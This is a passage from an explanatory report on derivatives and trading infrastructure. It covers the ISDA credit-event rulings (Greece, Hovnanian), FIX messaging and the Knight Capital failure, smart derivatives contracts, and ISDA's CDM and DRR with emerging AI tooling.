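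On 9 March Greece used the law to force the exchange on bondholders who had refused it, and the committee unanimously ruled the same day that this was a restructuring. This was consistent with its earlier ruling, because ISDA's definition required a restructuring to bind all holders of the debt, and the exchange had not done so until 9 March. An auction ten days later priced the bonds at 21.5 cents on the dollar, so sellers of protection paid the remaining 78.5 cents, or about $2.5 billion in total after offsetting positions.

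The payout came close to the bondholders' actual loss partly by luck. By the day of the auction, Greece had replaced most of the old bonds, giving holders €31.50 of new Greek bonds and €15 of notes from a European rescue fund for every €100 of old bonds. At the auction price, the new bonds were worth about €6.80, so the package was worth about €22 and the holders had lost about €78.

But the auction priced €100 of new bonds rather than the package. If the new bonds had traded at 60 cents, the swaps would have paid only €40, even though holders would have lost €66 because the package was worth about €34. ISDA's 2014 definitions addressed this by letting a buyer of protection on government debt deliver the package that replaced an old bond. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees updated their rules that September.

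### Hovnanian

In the Greek case, the committee had to decide whether a real loss met the contract's definition. Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, raised the opposite problem in 2018 when it agreed to miss a debt payment it could afford to make.

GSO, a credit investment firm owned by Blackstone, had bought protection against a Hovnanian default. GSO offered Hovnanian financing on better-than-market terms. In return, a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's 8 percent bonds, and Hovnanian would skip an interest payment on them, leaving only the subsidiary unpaid. The missed payment would be $1.04 million, just above the $1 million minimum for a credit event.

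The deal also created new bonds that paid low interest and did not mature until 2040, so they would trade far below face value even if Hovnanian remained healthy. If the auction price were based on these bonds, GSO would collect more on its swaps.

Solus, an investment firm that had sold protection, sued in January 2018, but a federal judge declined to block the deal. In April the American derivatives regulator warned that manufactured credit events might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May as planned. GSO and Solus then settled, and Hovnanian paid before its 30-day grace period ended, so no credit event occurred.

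The committee therefore never had to decide whether such a default counted. The definition then in force required only that a large enough payment remain unpaid after the grace period. Even a fully independent committee following this wording would have had little basis for ruling that the default did not count.

ISDA changed the definition in 2019. Under its Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement, a missed payment does not count as a credit event if it neither results from nor causes a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or finances. The supplement also gave parties a way to limit the gain from bonds issued far below face value. ISDA used a protocol to amend existing swaps, and the committees changed their rules to match in January 2020.

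The new test would probably have excluded Hovnanian's default, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether Hovnanian made a $1.04 million payment, while the committee has to judge the company's motives and finances to decide why it didn't. This gives members more room to favor their own positions.

### Voting with money at stake

A bank that has sold $100 million more protection on the airline than it has bought will pay $60 million if the committee finds a credit event and the auction price is 40. Another member may gain the same amount, and both may vote. Members can also affect a case by declining to answer the question. GlobalCapital's *ISDA DC decides on Noble Group, prompts questions on reform* reports that a committee prompted calls for change when it dismissed a question about whether the company Noble Group had defaulted.

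Each firm's vote is public, so a vote against plain evidence could damage its reputation. But firms don't have to publish their positions along with their votes, so an outsider who sees a bank vote no can't tell whether the bank would have lost money from a yes. Since 2016, the rules have required member firms to confirm that they have written policies on their committee work, and to keep records about the people who take part.

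The supermajority makes it harder for one group to control a ruling. Among the eleven firms in the July 2025 vote, the eight banks needed at least one investment firm to reach nine votes. Dealers also hedge many of their swaps and may have opposite positions on the same borrower. The safeguard is weaker if most members have sold protection, because they would all gain from the same answer. External review doesn't help in that case, since it happens only when members disagree.

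Speed is the best argument for having market firms decide disputes. The Greek ruling came on the day of the event, whereas courts were still deciding what Firth Rixson owed 14 years after Lehman failed. A credit default swap that took that long to pay would be of little use to an investor with losses to cover. Members who trade these contracts already know the definitions and can meet at short notice. But other experts could learn the definitions too, so a fast ruling does not require judges with money at stake.

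ISDA launched an independent review of the committees in December 2023. The law firm Linklaters recommended reforms, and Boston Consulting Group asked market participants about them in 2024. Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) reports that market participants supported most of the proposed changes, which focused on reducing conflicts of interest and making the process more efficient.

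In July 2025 the committees approved a separate Governance Committee, which can change their rules but may not take part in their rulings. ISDA (2025) says it controls neither the rules nor the decisions, although one of its own committees drafted the Governance Committee's charter. The law firm Ashurst lists ten banks among the new committee's members, along with investment firms, two clearing houses and the data company S&P Global. At least nine of the eleven firms that voted on the change received seats on the new committee.

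In June 2026 ISDA and the Governance Committee chose a division of S&P Global to run the process as independent administrator. As secretary, it will pass on questions, convene meetings and publish results, but it will not vote on credit events. Mondo Visione's *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global* (2026) also quotes ISDA's general counsel on another agreed change, a move toward a decision-making body whose members do not take part in the market. That would deal with the conflict of interest more directly than the earlier reforms, though the firms that trade the swaps would still hold most seats on the committee that writes the rules.

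## How the FIX protocol standardizes trading messages

Disputes are easier to settle if both sides have the same record of what they told each other. In electronic share trading, that record usually consists of FIX messages. An investment firm and a broker began designing the format in 1992, and their competitors soon joined them.

### From a private link to a public standard

Before FIX, investors mostly placed share orders by telephone, and firms that wanted to connect electronically generally had to build a separate connection for each counterparty. Bob Lamoureux, director of information at the fund manager Fidelity in 1991 and 1992, remembers 184 communications lines coming into its trading floor, along with "racks and racks of proprietary software" (WatersTechnology, *WorldStreet's Lamoureux*).

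Lamoureux and Jacques Perold of Fidelity designed a common format with Chris Morstatt and Jim Leman of Salomon Brothers, the New York bank that had also helped start ISDA. At first only the two firms used it. Euromoney's *Trading protocols* points out that FIX is a specification rather than software, so any firm can write a program that follows it.

A common format saves more work as more firms adopt it. Suppose 50 investors each trade with the same 20 brokers. If every pair designs its own format, the firms must maintain 1,000 formats. With a common format, each of the 70 firms adapts its software once, though it still has to set up and test each connection. Fidelity therefore gained whenever another broker adopted FIX. Salomon had to share the format with its rivals, but could use it with every investor that adopted it.

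The first public version, FIX 2.7, came out in 1994, according to Markets Media's *FIX Trading Community Celebrates 30 Years* (2024). Salomon's competitors Morgan Stanley, CS First Boston, PaineWebber and Goldman Sachs soon sat with the two founders on an executive committee. WatersTechnology's *Effort To Proselytize FIX In Europe Begins In Earnest* describes how the group lobbied European firms to adopt the format. Unlike ISDA, which dealers founded, FIX had a client among its founders.

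The organization later admitted exchanges, software vendors and trade associations. Alan Line, who helped lead the reorganization, said that firms were "no longer competing at the protocol level" (Finextra, *FIX opens membership; upgrades fixed income and derivatives*). Agreement is still difficult, and Saba and Klein, in *Standards Don’t Come Naturally*, blame vested interests and project deadlines. A standard takes a firm's time now and may not improve this year's profit.

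### Who owns and maintains FIX

Once thousands of firms depend on a format, its owner could start charging for it. To guard against this, a trust owns the assets of FIX Protocol Ltd, the British non-profit company behind the FIX Trading Community. The trust's deed requires the protocol to remain open and royalty-free forever, according to the FIX Trading Community's *Corporate Governance*.

Member firms do the technical and policy work through committees. The committees' co-chairs form a Global Steering Committee, which sets the yearly strategy and reports to the company's board. The FIX Trading Community's *Committees* lists co-chairs from banks such as UBS and Goldman Sachs, investors such as BlackRock, and exchanges such as Cboe. Separate committees cover asset types, trade stages and regions, and a Global Technical Committee maintains nearly all the standards.

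Non-members may join a new working group for two months or four meetings, whichever comes first. After that they generally have to leave unless their firm is becoming a member, although co-chairs can invite individual experts. Thousands of firms use FIX but only a little over 300 belong to the association, so most users don't regularly help write the standard. Because the meetings bring competitors together, members must follow a competition-law policy.

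New features arrive in numbered extension packs, which can be as small as one new value for one field. Unlike an ISDA protocol, an extension pack does not amend contracts. It takes effect between two firms only when both have changed their software, and many connections still run on older versions. Recent working groups have dealt with practical gaps. In October 2026, the association published a common way to report market outages (Jakubowski, *FIX Trading Community sets standards for market outage communications*, 2026) and guidance on how investors request margin information from brokers (Traders Magazine, *FIX Publishes Guidance for Asset Manager & Broker Margin Reporting*, 2026).

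### One order, message by message

A FIX message is a line of text made up of fields. Each field has a number, called a tag, followed by an equals sign and a value. An investor's order to buy 10,000 shares at no more than $20 would include these fields:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 35=D | This is a new order |
| 49=INVESTOR | Sender |
| 56=BROKER | Recipient |
| 34=8 | Eighth message the sender has sent in this session |
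| 11=X | The investor's own identifier for the order |
| 55=ABC | The share |
| 54=1 | Buy |
| 38=10000 | Quantity |
| 40=2 | Limit order, which sets a worst acceptable price |
| 44=20.00 | The limit price |

Some of these fields belong to the session layer, which makes sure messages arrive complete and in order. The others belong to the application layer, which carries the business content. This content keeps its meaning when sent over faster or newer connections.

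The broker answers with execution reports, which have message type 8. The FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* works through an order of this size:

| Message | Event | Status of the order | Bought so far | Still to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, from the investor | Order for 10,000 shares | – | – | – |
| 8, from the broker | Acknowledgment | New | 0 | 10,000 |
| 8, from the broker | 2,000 shares bought | Partially filled | 2,000 | 8,000 |
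| 8, from the broker | 1,000 shares bought | Partially filled | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 8, from the broker | 7,000 shares bought | Filled | 10,000 | 0 |

Each report gives the size of the latest purchase and the running total, so the investor's software can add up the purchases and compare its sum with the broker's total. If it missed the report of the 1,000-share purchase, its sum would be 9,000 when the broker's total was 10,000.

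The acknowledgment confirms that the broker has the order, but it does not guarantee that the investor will get any shares. An order can pass from "new" to "rejected" if a trader or an exchange turns it down after the broker's system has accepted it. FIX has a separate status, "stopped", for an order on which someone has guaranteed a price and quantity.

Cancellation needs similar care because messages can cross in transit. Suppose the investor asks to cancel after 2,000 shares have traded, and another 3,000 trade before the broker handles the request. The broker reports "pending cancel", which the standard defines as confirming only that the request was received. If the last 5,000 shares then trade, the broker rejects the cancellation as too late, and the investor has bought all 10,000. Without these intermediate states, the investor might assume the order was cancelled and buy the remaining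 shares elsewhere.

### Recovering a lost message

The receiver does not confirm each message as it arrives. Both sides number their messages and look for gaps, a method set out in the FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2020), which ISO (2022), the international standards body, has also published as a standard. Suppose the order above, message 8, goes missing on its way to the broker:

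1. The broker's software has processed message 7, so the next number should be 8.
2. Message 9 arrives. The software detects the gap and sets message 9 aside.
3. The broker sends a resend request, message type 2, for message 8.
4. The investor's software sends message 8 again with its original number. It sets tag 43 to Y, which marks the message as a possible duplicate, and adds the time of the first attempt.
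5. The broker's software finds no record of having processed message 8, so it processes the order and then turns to message 9.

The mark matters when the original message did arrive. A connection might break just after the broker processed the order, so the investor's software can't determine whether it got through and sends a marked copy. The broker's software ignores the copy because it has the mark and a number that was already processed. If a message arrives with an old number but no mark, the broker's software normally treats it as an error and ends the connection.

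The recipient can detect a gap only when a later message arrives, which could take hours if the lost order was the investor's last of the day. During quiet periods, each side therefore sends short "heartbeat" messages at an agreed interval, such as every 30 seconds. Heartbeats are numbered in the same sequence as orders, so the next one reveals the gap.

If the connection was down for ten minutes and the price has moved, the investor may no longer want the order to go through. Its software can then send an instruction to skip message number 8 instead of resending it. The specification makes the sender responsible for the results of that choice.

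The session layer cannot catch every duplicate. Suppose message 8 arrives, but the broker's trading system fails to acknowledge the order. The investor's trading system may send the order again as message 15, which the session layer treats as new because its number is new. The investor can set tag 97 to warn of a possible repeat, and the broker's trading system has to compare the order's identifier, X, with those it has already seen. FIX supplies the numbers and warnings, but a broker whose software ignores them can still fill the order twice and buy 20,000 shares.

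### What the messages do not settle

When the order is complete, the investor may owe $200,000 plus commission, and someone must deliver 10,000 shares. These duties come from outside FIX. The investor's agreement with the broker covers payment and commission, the exchange's rules determine when it may cancel a trade, and the law provides a remedy if someone refuses to perform. Firms also send some regulatory reports in FIX format, but the duty to report comes from regulators.

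FIX still helps with enforcement. Firms keep a record of numbered messages, which makes it harder for a firm that breaks its word to deny what it sent. In the introduction's game, this record can raise *p*, the probability of collecting compensation, but it does not provide *d*, the compensation itself. The record is also limited as evidence, because each firm keeps its own log and the encryption that protects a message in transit does not normally leave a signature that a court could check years later. If the two logs differ, the court has to look elsewhere, for example at the exchange's records.

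The standard also leaves some practical questions open. For example, the session-layer specification does not specify whether a broker should keep trying to buy the other 7,000 shares if the connection breaks after 3,000 have traded. The investor might want the order to continue, or might want it canceled because nobody can supervise it, so the two firms need to agree on what to do before a connection first fails.

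A document called the "rules of engagement" describes how a particular broker or exchange uses FIX. It may set the time between heartbeats, when message numbers return to 1, or how long to wait before repeating an unacknowledged order. The numbers must restart at the same time on both sides, and the specification warns that an unexpected reset can cause a firm to trade more than it ordered. Exchanges can also add their own recovery rules. For example, CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, calls for repeated resend requests while a gap in the message numbers continues.

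Like the Schedule to an ISDA Master Agreement, rules of engagement adapt a common text to one relationship. But the broker or exchange usually writes the rules, and its clients comply. Firms can express the rules in FIX Orchestra, a format that software can read, which reduces the work of turning a long document into code.

A broker or exchange normally tests a client's software before letting it trade. In a typical certification test, the client places, changes and cancels orders in a practice system and recovers from a simulated fault. Interactive Brokers requires its FIX engineers to lead this process. FIX has a field that marks a connection as a test, and according to the specification, a firm that fails to check it may lose money. Passing the test shows that two systems can exchange messages correctly, but not that the client can pay for what it orders or that its trading strategy makes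 sense.

### When one tag has several meanings

Differences remain even in basic messages. When 2,000 shares of a 10,000-share order trade, Cboe's *Execution Report Message Fields* specifies the value 1, for a partial fill, in the field that gives the reason for the report. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken uses F, for a trade. Newer versions of FIX replaced the separate codes for partial and complete fills with F. A program that recognized only F could miss a purchase at Cboe and buy the same shares again.

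Programmers can at least use published documents to allow for that difference. Brokers' own uses of tags cause more trouble, because two brokers can use the same tag to mean different things. One investment firm told a FIX working group that it had spent six months mapping its brokers' tags into a form that an AI agent could use reliably. In Global Trading's *FIX targets ‘machine-usable’ execution tags for AI agents*, Rebecca Healey, who co-chairs the group, warns that with such differences an AI model "falls apart straight from the start". An experienced trader knows each broker's habits and corrects for them without thinking, but someone has to write those habits down before software can do the same.

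Investors have solved a version of this problem before. They wanted brokers to report three facts about each trade:

| Tag | What it reports |
|---|---|
| 29 | Whether the broker acted as the client's agent or traded for its own account |
| 30 | Which market the trade took place on |
| 851 | Whether the order was waiting in the market and added liquidity, or removed it by trading with a waiting order |

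These facts help an investor judge whether a broker is serving it well, so a broker with something to hide has reason to leave them out. Even an honest broker gains little from being the only one to supply them. A head of dealing at an investment firm told Global Trading that the tags spread only after investors made them a condition of business: "no tags, no flow". If adding the tags costs a broker $50,000, and a client that pays $500,000 a year in commission would otherwise take its orders elsewhere, the broker has a strong reason to add them.

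Dealers could put similar pressure on clients to accept ISDA's Big Bang Protocol. A standard for AI agents could spread the same way if large buyers refused to deal with agents that did not meet it. This is an inference from the history of the tags, and nobody quoted in the article proposes it. A buyer with little business to offer would have less success.

### Tags for AI agents

The association formed its AI working group in Europe in 2024. *FIX Trading Community European AI Working Group* (Houstoun, 2024) reports that about 50 people attended a meeting held to gauge interest, and 20 became members. The group wants to extend the approach of tags 29, 30 and 851. Global Trading reports that the group plans fields for how urgent an order is, which certified algorithm handled it, and whether a machine led the decision and in what capacity. A later set of fields would record an agent's role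 and intent, so people could compare what a firm meant to do with what happened.

Hanane Dupouy-Moualil, a contributor to the group who works in algorithmic trading, would start with one agent and one narrow task, such as reading a client's order, working out what its tags mean and proposing a trading strategy. Language models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so she would require the agent to reply in a fixed format. This makes an answer easier to check but can't ensure that it is right, because an order mistakenly written for 100,000 shares instead of 10,000 would still fit the format.

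A field for intent has a similar limit. If an agent reports that it is buying shares to hedge a risk, the recipient can find that statement in a standard place but can't tell from the field whether it is true. The statement becomes more useful if someone can check it against the agent's later trades and penalize the agent if it was false. FIX could preserve the evidence, but a contract or the law would have to provide the penalty. This too is an inference, since the group presents the fields mainly as an audit trail.

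Most of what the association released on AI in the first eight months of 2026 concerned testing and regulation:

- In January the AI and algorithmic trading groups completed a response to the Singapore regulator's consultation on AI risk. The AI group then turned to the way agents would fit into trading, as the FIX Trading Community's *Trading & Data FIX Initiatives* (2026) records.
- In June the association released recommended practices for testing and certifying trading algorithms. They cover how to set up a test, run it, report the results and issue a certificate that says precisely which algorithm passed. Mondo Visione's *FIX Releases New Guidelines On Algo Testing And Certification* (2026) adds that the algorithmic trading group would next study agents, including how to send FIX content over agent message protocols such as MCP and A2A.
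- In August the AI group urged IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, to support industry-led global standards for governing, testing and certifying agents. Mondo Visione's *FIX Calls For Global Approach To AI* (2026) reports that the group's existing method for algorithms includes a test of whether an algorithm would contribute to market disorder.

None of these releases announces finished tags for an agent's role or intent. Dupouy-Moualil expected standardization to move more slowly than firms' own use of agents, because changing the tags affects many more parties. Firms may have some time, since traders in November 2026 still thought that agents able to do their job were far away, partly because of the danger of a rogue agent (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

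### Knight Capital and the reused flag

The AI group also plans to give some existing tags new purposes, which needs care, as a 2012 case shows. On 1 August that year, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The fault lay in Knight's own software and procedures, not in FIX. The account below follows the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

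Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its computers. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold so it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

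In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The new code used the same flag as Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete during the installation. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. Without its count, the old code kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that they were complete but did not tell the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that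 it did not own.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. During the crisis, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders kept arriving with the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

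The SEC faulted Knight for lacking basic controls, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or an automatic stop when the firm's total exposure passed a limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

A new flag would have been safer, because Power Peg would not have responded to it. The SEC's order does not discuss shared standards, but the same reasoning applies to them. If an association gives an existing tag a new meaning, some firms will update their software before others, and outdated software may act on the old meaning without reporting an error. Certification tests would catch some of these cases, but a test of Knight's router would have found the problem only if it had reached the eighth server, since the other seven would have passed.

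## Which contract terms can be turned into code

Firms that automate a derivatives contract run a risk like Knight's, because a program can pay money that nobody owes or end a trade that both sides want to keep. But the program can also pay what a reluctant debtor owes. In the introduction's game, this could raise *p*, the probability of collecting, to nearly 1 if the debtor's account holds enough money.

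A smart derivatives contract is one that software performs at least in part. In 2019, ISDA published guidelines on such contracts, and Clack and McGonagle published a paper examining how software could make payments under the Master Agreement. McGonagle worked for ISDA, so the two documents are not independent.

### Operational terms and judgment

An operational term requires a party to do something definite, such as paying 4 percent of $10 million on 1 March. Other terms depend on somebody's judgment. After a default, for example, the non-defaulting party must use commercially reasonable procedures to value the trades, and the older loss method requires a good-faith estimate. A program can average four dealers' quotes, but it can't determine whether it was reasonable to rely on those dealers during a panic.

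The Master Agreement also lets parties include a right to terminate if a merger leaves the other side "materially weaker", a phrase it does not define. They could replace this phrase with a fall of three grades in a credit rating, which a program can check, but the new rule would miss a company that fell only two grades while its debts doubled. Clack and McGonagle accept that parties could remove subjective wording to make automation easier, but warn that this could disrupt other parts of the contract. Wording is often vague on purpose, because an event may be too unlikely to be worth describing exactly, or the parties may be able to agree only on a vague term.

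Some operational terms are harder to code than Clack's earlier research had assumed. For example, a Confirmation for two currency options may tell the parties to set the price at which the options' sensitivities to the exchange rate cancel out, and a program needs an option-pricing model to do that. A program could, however, check a party's statement that it legally exists against an online company register before every trade, even though that statement doesn't tell anyone to do anything.

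The length of a clause is also a poor guide to how hard it is to code. The Master Agreement takes a long paragraph to explain payment netting, which is mostly subtraction. If A owes $1 million and B owes $800,000 on the same day, A pays $200,000. The right to suspend payments takes one short sentence but needs complicated code, because the program has to track every event that could count as a default.

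Clack and McGonagle sort these events by where they occur, since a program can respond only to what it can observe:

| Level | Example | What a program would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | A party misses a swap payment | Payment records |
| Relationship | A party no longer legally exists | A company register |
| Third party | A party defaults on loans from other banks | Its loan contracts and payments |
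| Exterior | A new law forbids a payment | The law of each relevant country, and how it applies |

ISDA doubted that a system that constantly monitored for insolvency proceedings would be worth the cost. Language models have probably made court notices cheaper to read since then, but they do not let a firm see its counterparty's private loan contracts.

### One payment clause as a program

The company in the introduction pays a fixed 4 percent on $10 million and receives the market rate. A program for the yearly payment needs only a few lines:

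```
on each payment date:
    fixed  = $10,000,000 × 4%
    moving = $10,000,000 × market rate
    if moving > fixed: bank pays company (moving − fixed)
    if fixed > moving: company pays bank (fixed − moving)
```

At a market rate of 5 percent, the bank pays $100,000. The program gets the rate from an outside data source, which programmers call an oracle. ISDA advises parties to agree in advance on how to correct a wrong input and who is responsible for it.

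Now suppose the bank doesn't pay. A programmer might add:

```
if the bank has missed a payment
   and the company has sent notice of it
   and the next local business day has ended without payment:
       end all the swaps
       calculate the closing sum and pay it
```

The conditions follow the 2002 form, as long as the program has the right calendar of bank holidays. But the last two lines remove the company's choice of whether to terminate.

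That choice can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the market rate was 5 percent for the year just ended but has since fallen to 2 percent, with three annual payments left. If the rate stays at 2 percent, the company will pay a net $200,000 a year, so to end the swap now it would owe the bank the present value of those payments, about $577,000. Subtracting the $100,000 the bank failed to pay leaves $477,000. The company sent notice to collect that $100,000, but the program would instead transfer $477,000 from the company to the bank that defaulted.

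The company could instead have kept the swap and pursued the bank for the missed payment. It could also have suspended its own payments, although the New York ruling against Metavante shows the danger of doing so for long. A version that preserves these choices looks more like this:

```
if the bank has missed a payment:
    tell the company that it may suspend its own payments
    if the company has sent notice of the missed payment
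       and the next local business day has ended without payment:
           tell the company that it may also terminate
    wait for the company's instructions

if the bank pays in full before the company terminates:
    withdraw both options
    resume any payments the company suspended
```

The right to suspend payments starts before the right to terminate. In ISDA's timeline, a bank misses a payment on Monday and defaults on Friday, when the grace period ends. Its counterparty can't terminate until Friday, but it can suspend its own payments on Monday, because that right also covers an event that could become a default. A program that made both rights wait for the end of the grace period would force the counterparty to pay a bank that might be about to fail.

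Even charging interest on a late payment may require a decision. The default rate is the recipient's cost of funding plus 1 percentage point. If the company borrows at 5 percent and the bank pays the $100,000 thirty days late, the interest is $500. A party may waive such an amount to please a good client, so Clack and McGonagle want the program to ask before charging it.

Clack and McGonagle recommend the same approach to defaults generally: the program should inform the parties and wait, perhaps listing actions for a person to choose from. A party could also program its answers in advance. But both parties have to approve the code, so each would know the other's answers. If the company's program always tolerated payments up to three days late, the bank could pay three days late every time without risking termination. Clack and McGonagle warn that a defaulter could exploit known responses.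 The contrast with program equilibrium, where readable code makes cooperation possible, is an inference.

They also considered letting artificial intelligence make the discretionary choices, but thought parties to large derivatives might not want this. Today's AI agents could read the news, estimate the closing sum and choose between terminating and waiting. The choice would still legally be the principal's if the principal had authorized the agent to make it, and the other side could still challenge the valuation as unreasonable. This is again an inference, since neither 2019 document discusses such agents.

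### A common description of each trade

Before two programs can perform the same contract, they need to describe it the same way. Suppose the company repays half its loan and agrees with the bank to cut the swap from $10 million to $5 million. The bank's system might record a smaller swap, while the company's records a cancellation and a new $5 million trade. Both systems now show a $5 million swap, but someone has to reconcile their different histories.

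The Common Domain Model (CDM) is a shared, machine-readable description of financial products, trades and the events that change them. It would represent the original swap, the reduction and the resulting $5 million swap in a standard form, and it includes functions that calculate the resulting swap from the original and the reduction. ISDA developed the CDM with trade associations for the bond and securities lending markets and with FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, which now hosts it. FINOS's *From Standards to Impact* lists maintainers from all three trade associations, JPMorganChase and two technology firms, REGnosys and TradeHeader. The model has been open source since early 2023, according to JPMorganChase's *JPMC Launches FINOS Open Source Solution*.

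A CDM record describes a promise, but the contract creates the duty to keep it. The CDM covers what a trade consists of and how an event changes it. Unlike FIX, it has no system for delivering messages. Firms can keep using the description of a trade for years after the last trading message.

The 2026 version moves closer to carrying out contracts. FINOS's *CDM 7* describes the first major parts of a Smart Contracts Framework, which represents how a process runs step by step. The framework starts with interest rate resets, when a swap's floating rate changes. Resets are a sensible place to begin because they normally follow a formula. The software tracks which steps are complete, stores the intermediate results and determines the next step. The new version also describes more of the legal documents around a trade, including credit support annexes.

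A-Team Insight points out that firms must convert their existing CDM 6 data to upgrade, and that the upgrade may affect stored records, connections between systems and test files. Two firms that upgrade at different times may therefore need to translate between versions of their common description.

### Reporting rules as shared code

The CDM's most developed use is reporting to regulators. Firms have to report details of their derivatives trades, and each used to write software based on its own reading of the rules, so two firms could file conflicting reports on the same swap.

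ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) replaces those separate readings with a shared one. According to ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023), an industry committee agrees on what a rule requires, and the DRR expresses that interpretation as free, open code built on the CDM. A firm feeds in its trade data and gets a report in the required format. It can also run the code alongside its own system to look for differences. Reporting rules contain ambiguities too, but the committee resolves them before the code runs, so nobody has to interpret the rules again for each trade.

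*Industry Perspectives on the ISDA DRR* (ISDA, 2025) lists four firms using the DRR in November 2025: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Japan Securities Clearing Corporation and Banque Pictet. Another 15 firms were testing it, and more than 20 institutions had helped develop it. The firms interviewed took an average of 12 to 21 months to install it, depending on their approach, but usually less than three months to add another jurisdiction. Some reported that ongoing costs fell by up to 50 percent. These were early adopters describing a project that ISDA promotes, so later users may save less.

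Adopters also reported that official data repositories accepted 100 percent of their submissions under Singapore's rules and 98.2 percent under the EU's. These rates do not measure accuracy directly, because a repository can accept a well-formed report that contains a wrong number. With shared code, every user may make the same mistake if the committee misreads a rule, though one correction can then fix it for all of them.

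More firms adopted the code in 2026. In March, ISDA (2026) announced that the London Stock Exchange Group had built it into TradeAgent, a platform that processes trades after execution. In April, ISDA (2026) reported that Natixis CIB, the investment banking arm of the French bank that signed the swap with Precise, was using both the CDM and DRR. The code then covered eight sets of rules, and ISDA had committed to covering 14 across nine jurisdictions. Only a handful of ISDA's more than 1,000 members are known to use the code, although other firms could use it through TradeAgent without installing it themselves.

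Strate, the only licensed repository for South Africa's derivatives reports, will publish the country's reporting rules as DRR code before reporting begins. ISDA calls this the first such case. Firms there will be able to start from the published code instead of each writing a first version from the legal text.

### Tracing and writing the code with AI

A firm that relies on shared code may have to explain to a regulator why it reported a particular value, and the reason may be recorded in the minutes of a meeting the firm did not attend. In March 2026, ISDA chose Gentek AI to build a tool that extracts decisions from working group minutes and links them to the code and the reporting rules (ISDA, 2026). ISDA launched it on 20 October as the DRR Tracer Agent. A user can look up any field in a report and see why the code fills it in that way. *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*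 (Srinivasan, 2026) describes the aim as making reporting more transparent and easier to audit. The tool can show that the working group chose an interpretation deliberately, but a regulator may still reject that interpretation.

ISDA (2026) also announced in April that it was developing AI agents to convert rule changes into DRR code and to extend the CDM in response to plain-language requests. An agent could draft a change much faster than a committee can meet, but firms would still need to review the draft, because the committee's agreement makes the code a common standard.

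Another obstacle is Rune, the specialized programming language behind the CDM. Few programmers know it, and language models have presumably seen far less of it than of common languages. *JP Morgan retools Isda's CDM for an AI world* (Jheeta, 2026) reports that the bank has contributed changes to Rune that could help more firms adopt the CDM. CDM 7 separately offers a version in Python, which most AI developers already use.

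### When text and code disagree

A firm can record one promise in several places. In the company's swap, the Confirmation might set the year at 360 days. A CDM record would store that choice in a field, and the payment program would divide by 360. If a programmer types 365 by mistake, the company underpays by $1,385 for a 91-day quarter.

| | Legal text | Shared data model | Executable code |
|---|---|---|---|
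| What it fixes | What each party owes and what follows a breach | How the parties describe the trade and its events | What the software does at each step |
| Who can change it | The parties | The model's maintainers for the format, the parties for their own terms | Whoever controls the program |
| An event nobody foresaw | A court can interpret the words | There may be no field for it | The program may stop or do something harmful |
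| A typical failure | Two readers disagree | Two firms use different versions | A mistake takes effect before anyone notices |

ISDA's guidelines suggest a clause saying that the natural-language contract prevails if the code conflicts with it. With that clause, the company still owes the missing $1,385. Alternatively, the guidelines suggest having lawyers confirm that the code has the intended legal effect.

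In 2017, ISDA and the law firm Linklaters distinguished two models for using code with a contract. In the "external" model, code only carries out the contract and has no legal force, so the text always prevails if the two conflict. In the "internal" model, some of the code is part of the contract. The swap could then contain two binding day counts, 360 in the text and 365 in the code, and the parties would need a clause ranking them. Clack and McGonagle assume the external model because it is simpler. They think the internal one could keep code closer to the contract, but lawyers would first have to establish whether courts in each country would enforce terms written as code.

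In *Computable Contracts in the Financial Services Industry*, Chaudhri (2022) proposes removing the conflict by having the parties sign the program itself. The paper turns parts of a car loan's automatic payment agreement into logical rules. The customer could query the program and simulate late payments before accepting it. Writing the rules also exposed a gap in the English text, which allowed for an "other due date" agreed between the parties without specifying where to find it. But a person would still decide whether the lender cancels the agreement, and Chaudhri says the wider plan needs substantial new research.

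Giving priority to the text doesn't reverse a payment. If the faulty program sends $477,000 to the failing bank, the company may have to claim it back alongside the bank's other creditors. Creditors of Lehman's main American derivatives subsidiary had recovered 31 percent by 2014. At that rate, the company would get about $148,000.

ISDA therefore suggests letting either party pause automatic payments during a dispute. The pause protects a company from a faulty program, but a debtor could use it to avoid paying, and *p* would fall back toward its old level. ISDA's collateral rules point to a compromise, though applying them to automatic payments is an inference. The program could pay the undisputed part at once, as the credit support annex requires for collateral, and send the rest to an independent custodian until someone decides the dispute. A debtor would then gain little by pausing payments,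 and if it became insolvent, the other side would not have to recover the disputed money from it.

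## What regulators permitted, required and left to the industry

A court or a program can do little for a creditor if the contract is illegal, a risk American swap dealers faced in the 1980s. Since then, regulators have permitted the industry's contracts, pressed dealers to fix a problem that none of them could fix alone, imposed their own requirements, and let ISDA draft terms that regulators later made compulsory.

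### Permission to trade

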